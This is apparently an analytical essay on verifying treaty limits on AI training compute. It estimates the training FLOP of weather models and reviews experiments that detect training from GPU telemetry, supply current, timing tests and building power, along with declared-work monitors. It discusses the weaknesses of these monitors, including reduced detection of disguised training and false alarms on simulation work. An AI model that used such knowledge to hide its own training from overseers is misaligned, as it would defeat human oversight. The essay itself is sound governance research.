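*GraphCast* (2022) describes a Google model that trained for about four weeks on 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips. *One2N* (2026) lists them as TPU v4 chips, which Google rates at 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Four weeks is 2.42 million seconds, so at full utilization the run would have used 32 × (275 × 10^12) × (2.42 × 10^6), or 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have reached 10^22 FLOP only if utilization was at least 47 percent.

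The true figure was probably much lower. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five weather models on H100s. GraphCast reached only about 10 trillion FLOP/s, 1 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, because its network is memory-bound. At that utilization, the original run would have used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. Google used different chips, so its utilization could have been several times higher, but the original run almost certainly stayed below 10^22 FLOP. The 32 chips it used were equivalent to only 8.9 H100s, so a laboratory could train a similar model on a cluster below MIRI's speed limit.

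For one newer model, the chips and training hours alone don't show whether the run needed approval. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports three training stages: 78 hours on 1,024 H100s, 15 hours on 512 A100s and 8 hours on 256 H100s. At full 16-bit speed, these add up to 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, so the run would cross the approval threshold at a utilization of just 3.3 percent. Yu and colleagues measured 37 percent for Aurora, a Microsoft weather model, and at that rate FourCastNet 3 would have taken 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But SFNO, an earlier model from the same family, reached only about 1 percent even without delays in loading data, and at that rate FourCastNet 3 would have taken 3 × 10^21. Even at full speed, the run would have stayed below the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

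The table applies the same formula to more models. The figures for the European weather center's AIFS-CRPS come from *U-Cast* (2026), and those for Aurora come from *One2N*. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) converts the training of FGN (Google's WeatherNext 2) into H100-days. The figures for PARADIS come from *Learning to Advect* (2026), and those for ASTRA come from *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026).

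| Model | Reported training | FLOP at full 16-bit speed | Utilization needed for 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | three stages, up to 1,024 H100s | 3.0 × 10^23 | 3.3% |
| AIFS-CRPS, finer version | 128 H100s, 7 days | 7.7 × 10^22 | 13% |
| FGN, one of four networks | about 450 H100-days | 3.8 × 10^22 | 26% |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4s, about 4 weeks | 2.1 × 10^22 | 47% |
| Aurora, pretraining | 32 A100s, about 2.5 weeks | 1.5 × 10^22 | 66% |
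| PARADIS | 16 H100s, about 8 days | 1.1 × 10^22 | 91% |
| ASTRA | 449 H200-hours | 1.6 × 10^21 | out of reach |

Most of these models were probably below the threshold. That probably includes AIFS-CRPS, although it looks large, because Yu and colleagues measured only 34 trillion FLOP/s for its predecessor AIFS, about 3.4 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak. Whether FGN was below the threshold may depend on what counts as one training run. Its forecasts combine four separately trained networks, and if a regulator added their training computation together, a utilization of 6.5 percent would be enough to reach the threshold.

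PARADIS used 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's speed limit allows without registration. An inspector who used MIRI's assumed speed for such a cluster would conclude that the eight-day run had passed 10^22 FLOP. At a more realistic utilization of 40 percent, the run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

The computation needed to train weather models is also falling. According to the conversion in the ASTRA paper, training FourCastNet 3 took about 150 times as much computation as training ASTRA, which forecasts on a grid of the same spacing. Fewer weather models will come near the threshold unless developers use the saved computation for finer grids.

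### Three ways to define the restricted activity

A rule could restrict any use of a neural network, any fitting by gradients, or only training above a certain size. Treaty proposals generally take the last approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested limits on training compute from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The two broader definitions still matter because a monitor that looks for network-like computation or for backward passes would apply them in practice, even if the treaty restricted only large training runs.

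| Program | Any neural network | Any gradient-based fitting | Training above 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upscaling, frame generation, denoising, AI video effects | yes | no | no |
| Radiance cache, Disney's lighting tool | yes | yes | no |
| Neural force field refitted during a simulation | yes | yes | no, at usual sizes |
| FLARE and VASP force fields | no | mostly no | no |
| Gaussian splatting without a network | no | yes | no |
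| Differentiable simulation, 4D-Var | no | yes | depends on size and on the meaning of "AI" |
| Training a weather model or surrogate | yes | yes | a few weather models |
| Running a finished weather model or surrogate | yes | no | no |

If a rule restricted all neural networks, inspectors would not have to separate training from inference, which can use the same chips and much the same arithmetic. The rule would also cover harmful uses of finished models. But it would apply to every game with DLSS turned on, and a chemist could avoid it by switching from a neural force field to a Gaussian process. It would affect the most people and do little to target dangerous systems.

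A rule on gradient-based fitting would be harder to evade by redesigning the model than a rule on neural networks. Developers train all of today's large AI models with gradients, and nobody has a comparably efficient way to fit billions of parameters. A developer could invent a structure that falls outside the legal definition of a neural network, but would probably still have to train it with gradients. Such a rule would not affect ordinary upscaling and denoising, but it would restrict wing design, radiance caches in games, and 4D-Var, which many conventional weather forecasts depend on.

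A size limit avoids nearly all of this. The justification for one is that small training runs pose little danger, because total training compute largely determines what a model can do, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues. With a limit of 10^22 FLOP, only a few of the largest weather models among the programs described here might need approval. With a limit of 10^21, the lowest proposed, PARADIS would need approval if its utilization was above about 9 percent, and GraphCast if its utilization was above about 5 percent.

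The size limit seems clearly the best of the three, but it is the hardest to check from outside. Utilization among the weather models varied by a factor of more than 30 even without data-loading delays, so an inspector needs trustworthy operation counts or a rerun of part of the work. The limit also needs a definition of what to count. Scher and colleagues count processes that optimize an AI's parameters. Whether that includes a radiance cache or a typical Gaussian scene hardly matters, because neither comes near 10^22 FLOP. It could matter for a weather center that ran 4D-Var on a machine the size of JUPITER, so the treaty would need to state whether the starting state of a forecast counts as an AI's parameters.

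## Experiments that classify workloads from power and telemetry

Any of these rules would require inspectors to find out what a GPU is running without simply trusting its owner. One approach is to record power use or telemetry (readings a GPU reports about itself, such as temperature and memory use) while it runs known programs, then train a workload classifier on the recordings. In recent experiments, such classifiers recognized undisguised AI training almost every time. Researchers know much less about how often the classifiers would mistake rendering or simulation for training, because they tested few such programs and the main published error rates combine them with other work.

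### Earlier work with cooperative users

Supercomputing centers had a reason to identify the programs on their machines before anyone proposed limits on AI, because users sometimes misused them. In 2014, for example, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether a single power sensor could reveal such misuse. The sensor covered a rack of 36 CPU servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Between 2015 and 2017, they ran twelve benchmark programs 50 times each. The programs imitate common scientific computations, including Fourier transforms and sparse solvers. For individual programs, up to 97 percent of the classifier's identifications were correct, and it recognized up to 95 percent of the runs. The experiments did not consider users who disguise their work. In *Verifying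 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) notes that other power studies on supercomputers also assume users do not do this.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 jobs from a cluster of V100 GPUs and invited others to classify them. Each sample held about a minute of seven GPU readings, such as power, temperature and memory in use. Their best classifier identified which of 26 types of neural network a job used about 93 percent of the time. Accuracy with the same method dropped to 82 percent on the first minute of each job, possibly because programs load and prepare data in much the same way whatever they do afterward.

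All 3,430 jobs in the challenge trained neural networks, so it tested only whether a classifier can distinguish one kind of training from another. Some later papers, including the largest recent study of GPU telemetry, still cite it as evidence on whether a classifier can distinguish training from rendering or simulation.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari wrote that study. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would depend on this kind of monitoring. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report through standard software: how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the program.

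None of the nine readings directly measures number format, tensor core activity or the number of operations, so the classifier can't use the most informative markers of training. It also can't detect individual time steps in a fast simulation, because one reading per second can properly capture only cycles that last two seconds or longer, and GROMACS can complete more than 10,000 steps in that time.

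The classifier works from slower patterns and from overall levels:

1. It divides each run into overlapping windows, normally 30 seconds long.
2. It calculates 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a reading follows its own earlier values. The remaining features include the growth of memory use and the share of time the GPU is idle.
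3. It passes the features to a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether average power exceeds a certain value, and each tree learns its questions from a different random sample of the data.
4. It combines the trees' answers into a probability that the GPU is training a network.

For a reading x with average x̄, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

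r(k) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

A value near 1 at a delay of ten seconds means that high readings tend to come ten seconds after other high readings, as in a program that repeats a ten-second cycle.

Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-stage version for practical use. The first stage separates AI from everything else, relying heavily on absolute levels such as peak memory and power. The second separates training from inference using only patterns over time. The first stage might misclassify a simulation that fills the memory and draws a lot of power as AI, but the simulation would trigger an alarm only if its pattern over time also resembled training.

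The data come from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200. With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed its accuracy. The detection rate was lower for some deliberately disguised training, both in this study and a later one by Gargiulo and Kulp.

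### False alarms on non-AI work

Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither. Unlike the 286 configurations in the study's comparison of arithmetic intensity, these 185 runs include real non-AI programs:

- 65 were scientific computations, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations, which calculate the forces among many objects.
- 36 were rendering or video processing, with programs such as Blender, which makes 3D images and animation, and FFmpeg, which converts video.
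- 36 were cryptocurrency mining.
- 34 were recordings of an idle GPU.
- 14 were other programs.

The false alarm rate of 3.06 percent pools these runs with inference, so the rate for any one group could be higher. If runs contributed similar numbers of windows, the false alarms would be equivalent to about 16 of the 537 runs without training. The rate for non-AI work would be zero if all of these were inference, and 8.9 percent if all were non-AI work. If all were rendering and video, nearly half of that group would have set off alarms. Such an extreme concentration is unlikely, but the pooled rate doesn't rule it out.

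Rahman and Tajdari also report 100 percent accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier's training data include every GPU model. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06 percent false-alarm rate, since all the work that could cause a false alarm was undisguised. The two results may come from different ways of dividing the data.

A researcher with an unusual program needs to know how the classifier handles programs it has never seen. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by removing one undisguised workload at a time from the training data and classifying it. Accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. Because they had about 90 such workloads, a program misclassified in every window would lower the average by only 1.1 percentage points. The average could therefore reflect small errors across many programs or complete failure on two of them.

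The paper gives the number of distinct non-AI programs as 19 in its text and 16 in a table, and neither number produces the stated total of 162 when added to the 93 training and 40 inference workloads. Both numbers are small. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n programs chosen at random from those people use, the share of all such programs it would misjudge could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence. That is 17 percent for 16 programs and 15 percent for 19. Running the same program on nine cards gives more recordings but doesn't increase n.

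The recordings are also short. All 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours, or five minutes each on average. At that length, the 36 rendering and video runs would total three hours. That can cover only a small part of what an artist does in a working day, which includes loading scenes, adjusting materials, waiting and rendering final images.

### Results on other chips

A classifier trained on one consumer laptop card was often right less than half the time on data center chips, which can be worse than guessing because it chooses between only two answers. A likely cause is that absolute readings differ in scale between chips. The laptop card has 6 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 192, so a memory reading that is high for the laptop card is very low for the B200. Classifiers trained on one data center chip and tested on another were consistently more than 90 percent accurate.

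Pooling the data solved most of this problem. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100 percent on eight of them and slightly lower on the B200. This is good evidence that a regulator could monitor a new Nvidia model without first collecting data on it. But many of the same programs had also run on the other models, so the test provides little evidence about how the classifier would handle a new program on a new chip.

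The tests also left out hardware that important non-AI users rely on. They included no workstation card like Pixar's RTX A6000 and no AMD GPUs, which the supercomputers Frontier and LUMI use. Each run used a single computer with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari describe only AI programs running on multiple GPUs, so their results don't show how the classifier would classify a simulation or a large Fourier transform divided among several GPUs.

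### Measurements outside the GPU

The owner of a machine controls the software that reports telemetry and could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared telemetry with readings from an ordinary smart plug while running 49 workloads on a desktop with an RTX 5080. For undisguised workloads, each additional watt in the GPU's own reading corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall. A meter outside the computer could therefore provide a rough check on the telemetry.

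Wall power also includes the power drawn by the CPU, and Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a monitor could combine wall power measurements with telemetry to detect activity that the GPU readings miss. Regulators would have to be careful about treating heavy CPU use as suspicious, since Pixar's renderer and the ICON climate model can use CPUs and GPUs together.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the supply current of one H200 GPU with a probe clamped around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. They classified the recordings with a random forest that first separates AI from non-AI work and then training from inference.

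Gargiulo and Kulp's probe registers only changes in current, and their 30 features don't depend on the size of the signal. The classifier therefore can't use average power, which Rahman and Tajdari's first stage relies on. Most of the features describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the others describe how the current rises and falls over time. The classifier sorted the recordings into the three classes with about 97 percent accuracy, including recordings of language models absent from its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55 percent accurate. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when they kept only one in 256 samples, so a much slower and probably cheaper instrument might be enough.

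### Small kernels in place of full programs

The 250 non-AI recordings cover an idle GPU and 24 kernels, with ten recordings of each. Kernels are single GPU operations, which the researchers ran in a loop. They include sorting, copying data, generating random numbers, Fourier transforms and multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. The last two are central to many simulations.

At least seven of the kernels also appear in neural networks: four matrix products, a convolution (which applies a small filter across an image), a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) and a normalization step. These are useful test cases because they use a network's arithmetic without training one, which makes them harder to classify than copying or sorting.

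A kernel run in a loop still behaves differently from a complete program. GROMACS switches among many operations within each time step, and a path tracer alternates between following rays and running shaders. These changes could produce periodic patterns in the same frequency range as those from AI work, and a single looped kernel probably produces fewer of them. The experiment may therefore make non-AI work seem easier to recognize than it would be in a real laboratory or studio.

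The overall results also leave the error rate for non-AI recordings uncertain. At the full sampling rate, accuracy was 96.6 percent, which means about 32 mistakes in 930 recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp also give an average F1 score of 0.955. The F1 score of a class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of recordings correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number wrongly assigned elsewhere. The average gives all three classes equal weight.

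Very different mistakes could produce these results. If the classifier labeled 32 inference recordings as training and made no other errors, its average F1 score would be 0.955, and it would classify all the non-AI work correctly. The score would also be 0.955 if it labeled 20 non-AI recordings as inference and 12 as training, but it would then misclassify 13 percent of the non-AI work, 8 percent as inference and 5 percent as training.

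### Timing tests that measure competition for the chip

A regulator who can't trust the telemetry could also give the GPU a task and time the answer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four such tasks on two Nvidia data center GPUs, a T4 and an H100. Three of the tasks take longer when another program is using the same parts of the chip. One is a memory-intensive search through many possible answers, another is a long series of calculations on the ordinary cores, each of which needs the previous result, and the third multiplies large matrices on the tensor cores.

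The fourth task checks whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's memory. If the owner has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the answer takes longer. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the added delay was more than 350 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

Monfared and colleagues used only language models as competing programs, so they have no results for non-AI work. The memory test would probably react the same way to a simulation that needed the same space. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, the test's block would leave only 20 gigabytes for the owner's work. A climate model already limited by memory would need many more chips if each had to reserve most of its memory for the test.

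Comparing how much the tensor core task and the ordinary core task slow down might provide more information, because a grid simulation should slow the ordinary core task more, while a large neural network should slow the tensor core task more. This comparison would not identify a chemistry program that uses tensor cores to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or calculate rates of false alarms and missed detections, so their tests are not yet a sufficient basis for clearing or accusing anyone.

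### Power readings from real simulation programs

In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded several complete simulation programs alongside AI programs. They wanted to predict how a program would respond to a lower clock speed by finding a known program with similar power use. They were not trying to detect training, but their results show how closely simulation and AI can resemble each other by one measure.

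They recorded power every one to two milliseconds on an AMD MI300X. They kept the readings above half the chip's rated power, sorted them into bins a tenth of the rated power wide, and calculated the share in each bin. Every program thus became a list of shares v. They compared two programs v and w by cosine distance:

d = 1 − (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical. A program with shares of 10, 20 and 70 percent in three bins has a distance of only 0.017 from one with shares of 10, 30 and 60 percent.

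By this measure, the scientific programs LAMMPS (molecular dynamics), LULESH (fluids under shock) and LSMS (electronic structure of materials) were in the same group as the image generator Stable Diffusion, some language model inference, and training of the image recognition network ResNet-50. Another group contained MILC, which simulates the forces between quarks, along with training runs of a language model and a smaller version of the ResNet-50 task. When Jain and colleagues added a new language model running inference, its closest match was MILC, at a distance of 0.01.

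Two programs in the same group can still be distinguishable. LAMMPS and ResNet-50 were further apart than any other pair in their group. The list of shares also discards the order of the readings, so a program that switches between high and low power every few milliseconds can have the same shares as one that switches once a minute. A classifier that uses patterns over time could separate them easily. The comparison is mainly evidence against relying on power levels alone, which is a concern for the first stage of Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage classifier.

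Jain and colleagues also found that one program can look quite different with different inputs. On a small problem, MILC used little power and spent much of its time waiting for memory. On a larger problem, it used more of the GPU's arithmetic capacity and moved into the same group as the training runs. Testing MILC at one problem size would therefore give only weak evidence about its behavior at another.

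LSMS shows why recordings need to be long enough. It does most of its work on the CPU and uses the GPU only to invert matrices, so the GPU is almost idle for long periods between short bursts of high power. One cycle lasts tens of seconds, so a five-second recording could contain only the idle phase or only the matrix work, and neither would identify the program.

### Detection from the power of a whole building

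With a single power meter for an entire data center, inspectors would not need to attach a probe to every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that looks for the repeated steps of a training run in the building's total power. In simulated data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The simulations compared training with inference, so neither figure applies to a data center running climate models or render jobs.

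Large simulations can also have slow, regular cycles. At the speed ICON reached on JUPITER, its ocean and atmosphere models exchange data about every 4.1 seconds of real time. If the chips wait for each other during the exchange, the building's power might dip at that interval, much as it can when chips pause between training steps. The method might confuse the two workloads if their dips are similar in size and shape, but only measurements on a running climate model could show whether they are.

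### Missing trades and programs

The table lists the non-AI programs in each experiment. Except for Copos and Peisert's CPU rack, all the hardware consists of GPUs.

| Experiment | Non-AI programs | Hardware | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | 12 scientific benchmarks | 36 CPU servers | up to 97% of identifications correct, up to 95% of runs recognized |
| Tang and colleagues | none | V100 | about 7% among types of neural network |
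| Rahman and Tajdari | 16 or 19, including Fourier transforms, n-body simulation, Blender, FFmpeg, mining and idle | nine Nvidia models | 3.06% false alarms, pooled with inference |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | idle and 24 small kernels | one H200 | about 3% over three classes |
| Monfared and colleagues | none | T4 and H100 | no error rates |
| Jain and colleagues | several full simulation programs and graph analysis | MI300X, with some measurements on A100 | no test of training detection |

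Game development is the clearest omission. None of these studies lists a game, a game engine, light baking or automated game testing among its programs. The video work is limited to FFmpeg and similar processing, and doesn't include a person editing footage by applying effects, correcting color and moving back and forth through it. Blender is the only named renderer, so the results may not apply to a film studio's renderer with scenes that nearly fill the card's memory.

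The papers on training detectors give no named results for climate and weather models, engineering software that simulates airflow or stress, complete molecular dynamics programs such as GROMACS, or any Folding@home or BOINC project. An n-body simulation is a reasonable substitute for some of the force calculations in molecular dynamics, but it lacks the regular Fourier transforms and the communication between GPUs. Quantum chemistry and radio astronomy programs would be especially useful to test because some of them consist largely of matrix products.

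Programs that contain neural networks need a different kind of test, because "AI" and "non-AI" are not enough to describe them. Blender can use a neural denoiser, so a rendering job may include inference. Jain and colleagues recorded power readings from DeePMD, a molecular dynamics program that predicts forces with a neural network, and they fell in the same group as those from some training runs. A classifier might recognize the network in such a program and still be wrong about whether the program was training it. Neither training detector has a reported test on a game that trains a radiance cache as it runs, or on a simulation that stops occasionally to refit its force field.

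Kimpson's later experiment doesn't fill these gaps, since its non-AI work consists of matrix multiplication, memory-bound kernels and artificial periodic signals. A stronger test would keep every version of each test program out of the classifier's training data and report errors separately for each trade. It would also need many more programs. By the formula above, a classifier would have to classify about 300 randomly chosen programs correctly, with no errors, to show at 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent.

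## Experiments with monitors that accept only declared work

If operators declared in advance what a machine would run, inspectors would not need to recognize every simulation. A declared-work check compares a GPU's activity with recordings of the work its operator has declared and flags activity that doesn't match. It needs no recordings of prohibited AI training, unlike a classifier that learns from labeled examples.

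Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose the following procedure:

1. The operator gives inspectors temporary access to the code, so they can be sure which program is running.
2. The inspectors record the chips' activity, such as power draw and network traffic, and fit a model to the recordings.
3. The inspectors give up their access. From then on, the model compares the chips' activity with the approved recordings.
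4. If the activity doesn't match, the inspectors review the code. They either find a violation or add the new work to the model.

The procedure protects secrets. A language model should produce much the same readings whether people ask it about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record the readings on harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones. Scher and Thiergart expect a large fraction of AI chips to run a fairly small number of workload types. Inspectors need access to the code again for each new type with a distinct pattern, so the procedure suits sites whose work rarely changes.

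*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea for accounting. Inspectors count the hours that chips were active (H) and the hours in which the physical readings matched a declared workload (M). The unexplained share is 1 − M/H. This version requires only that declared work explain a high enough fraction of the total, so a few unmatched jobs need not be a problem. Inspectors could make the recordings on their own similar hardware, but the recordings would then have to remain valid on the operator's machine.

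### Kimpson's test on one GPU

Kimpson tested a declared-work check in November 2026, using 23.4 hours of supply-current measurements from a single H200. The declared work was one small language model, with 168 million parameters, reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

The check divides the signal into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each window's shape, ignoring its size. It then uses an isolation forest, a collection of 500 trees that split the declared windows at random until each is alone. An unusual window takes few splits to separate from the rest. Its score is

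s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits it takes and c is the typical number for that amount of data. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the level that 5 percent of a separate set of declared windows exceeded. By the formula, a window exceeds it if the trees isolate it in less than about two thirds of the typical number of splits. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

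The table gives the results for a day of recordings that Kimpson excluded from the fit. The classifier in the last column learned from examples of training, declared work and non-AI work on the same card.

| Work | Hours | Declared-work check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared text generation | 0.475 | no alarms | 3 alarms, 1.0% of the time |
| Declared idle | 8.35 | 1 alarm, under 0.1% of the time | no alarms |
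| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 | 4 alarms, 99.8% of the time | no alarms |

The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. But the GPU was idle for most of those 8.8 hours, and the test day included no prompt reading. If a type of work raises no alarms in t hours, its true alarm rate could still be as high as −ln(0.05)/t at 95 percent confidence. For text generation, which raised none, that limit is 6.3 alarms per hour.

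At one false alarm per 8.8 hours for each GPU, a data center that checks 1,000 GPUs separately would have about 113 false alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so the expected number could be anywhere from about 3 to 630 an hour.

### Correct alarms on harmless work

The non-AI work lasted 57 minutes, and the check's alarm was on for all but about seven seconds of it. Kimpson counts this as correct because nobody had declared the work. A GPU may run only what its operator has listed, so an undeclared simulation breaks the rule just as undeclared training does. The simulation doesn't break any limit on AI training, but its user could face an investigation, and perhaps have to hand over unpublished code, because the list was incomplete.

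Inspectors couldn't use the scores to decide which alarms to investigate first. Training and non-AI work both scored between 0.66 and 0.71, and a higher score means only that the work is less like the recordings. The check also flagged every window of a run that calculated parameter updates and then discarded them, so an alarm isn't proof that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

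A regulator could run a classifier alongside the check and start by investigating the alarms that the classifier also labels as training. In Kimpson's data, this would have put all the non-AI work last. It might not work as well for a chemistry program that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

Kimpson's non-AI work did not include complete programs. This omission matters less here than in a test of a classifier, because the check flags anything unlike the reference, and a real simulation probably also differs from a small language model. Simulation users most need to know whether a simulation would run without raising alarms after they had declared it. Kimpson's experiment can't show this, because all the declared work was inference or idle time.

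### How long a recording stays valid

The same work can look different to a monitor from one day to the next. For each of three runs on different days, Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows from about four minutes of text generation. On average, a reference flagged 29 percent of the text generation from the other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of its own run. A researcher could therefore trigger alarms by rerunning an unchanged simulation a few days after recording it.

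Recording over several sessions seems to solve most of this problem. With the full reference, recorded over several days, the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows of text generation, each the first window of a run. This result isn't directly comparable with those from the short references, which were also smaller and used a different threshold rule. Still, a computing center would be wise to record each program on several days before relying on the check.

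Omissions from the reference had a larger effect. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the check flagged every window of it, even though the same language model was running. When the reference contained only text generation, the check was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time, so an operator would have to declare idle time as well to avoid these alarms.

Ordinary operations could also trigger the detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed to monitor a whole building's power use. On a real A100, they found a cycle of two to three seconds that the card's own power management produced whenever the load varied. Regular cycles may also come from non-AI programs, servers that only read prompts, and servers that process a large batch of questions overnight. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless signals for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers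 do for their detectors. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile this list.

### An AI company with a few models

A company that serves three language models would need a reference with seven categories, which are reading prompts and generating text for each model, plus idle time. One detector could probably cover all seven, since Kimpson's covered three. The company's engineers know what is running because they installed it, and they can schedule new recordings before each release.

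The list could still grow. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the same model on 16 H100s and on 128 would count as one type of work or two. Kimpson did not test how the effort of recording increases with the number of models or with changing demand.

Even so, such a company might prefer this design to a classifier. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings. One, which had also learned from disguised training, labeled every window of Kimpson's prompt reading as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of the windows but missed one of the disguised training runs entirely. With a declared-work check, the company can prevent such false alarms by recording its own prompt reading in advance. On this evidence, AI companies have reason to prefer the declared-work check, and simulation users the classifier.

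### A university cluster with changing codes

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a university cluster on which 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 GPU jobs in ten days. Chemistry reserved 38.2 percent of the GPU time, chemical and biological engineering 22.7 percent, mechanical engineering 11.6 percent and computer science 4.9 percent. Chemists also train networks, so these shares don't separate simulation from AI, but they do show that declarations would have to cover many unrelated fields. If each user introduced one new type of work in those ten days, inspectors would have to review an average of 15 programs a day.

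The center's staff often couldn't write the list themselves. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators generally know only the names of jobs and program files, which users can choose freely. Some compilers name every program "a.out" by default, and a Python program may appear only as "python".

Jakobsche and colleagues collected more detail from 12 volunteers on the supercomputer LUMI. One volunteer ran the ICON climate model as 175 different program files in 64 jobs. The differences could come from compiler settings, software versions, edits to the code or separate parts of the model. GROMACS was much simpler, with two volunteers using identical copies of one file.

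The 175 files might need fewer than 175 recordings, since many of them may draw power in nearly the same way. But one file may need several, because a program's power use can change with the size of the problem, as MILC's did. Nobody has yet measured how many recordings a program like ICON would need.

AI agents that write and run code may make the list change faster. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that 1,611 users of Harvard's research cluster submitted about 7.1 million jobs between July 7 and August 1, 2026, including jobs that used only CPUs. Coding agents accounted for a substantial share. An agent can revise a program and resubmit it within minutes, but recording it in several sessions takes days, even if each recording is short.

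### Whether researchers can declare their work in advance

The main argument for declarations is that they make the rule clear. Kimpson points out that unusual behavior is hard to detect when the range of permitted behavior is open-ended, and that a duty to declare everything limits that range to what has been declared. Researchers would know how to avoid an alarm, whereas a chemist whose program was mistaken for training by a classifier might never learn why and would have no obvious way to fix the problem.

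Researchers could object that they often can't know in advance what they will run. A student may change a program in response to each result. If each change might require a new recording, the student would have to wait, stick to old code or risk an alarm. At a university, this objection seems stronger than the argument for clarity, but not at a company that serves a few models.

Software could do part of the listing. Jakobsche and colleagues' tool measures how similar program files are, and it matched an unlabeled program to a known copy of ICON. It can't yet examine programs inside containers, a common way of packaging software. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) uses similar comparisons to find users who depart from their usual software, but researchers also change software whenever they start a new project.

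Another option is to record groups of similar programs instead of each program, but the groups that Jain and colleagues defined by power are too broad for this because they mix simulation with training.

Baker and colleagues list other ways to check non-AI work in AI data centers. Inspectors could read the code openly if it isn't sensitive, which would suit much academic research. They could also develop a check for a particular kind of simulation. For example, many long simulations save their state at intervals, so an inspector could rerun the program from one saved state and see whether it reaches the next. Moving the work to CPUs would avoid the need for these checks but would slow many programs severely.

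Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI and non-AI work in separate data centers, partly so that monitoring doesn't affect other users. That could protect a center that only runs simulations, but a university whose chemists and machine learning researchers share GPUs would have to divide its cluster or buy a second one.

An allowance for unexplained work, as in Baker and colleagues' accounting, would disturb researchers least, but its size depends on the training limit. Under the assumptions behind MIRI's cluster limit, reaching the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours. Harvard's users used 724,120 GPU-hours in those 26 days. If all the GPUs were H100s, 0.4 percent of that time would be enough to reach the monitoring threshold, and 39 percent would be enough to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Slower GPUs would raise both percentages. An allowance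 based only on the prohibition threshold could therefore be much larger.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Reaching it would take nearly four times all the GPU time in the Harvard data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding undeclared training runs of that size by identifying the largest cloud customers and mapping large clusters, which would not require a list of every program. The paper associates such runs with tens of thousands of AI chips, whereas Harvard's users were using about 1,160 GPUs at a time on average.

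## Limits built into graphics cards against one kind of work

A graphics card can enforce a restriction without an inspector by running one kind of work slowly and the rest at full speed. Nvidia tried this against cryptocurrency mining in 2021, on cards it sold to the public. For much longer, it has built gaming cards that are slow at some kinds of arithmetic, and it has used the license for its driver software to keep those cards out of data centers.

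### The mining limiter of 2021

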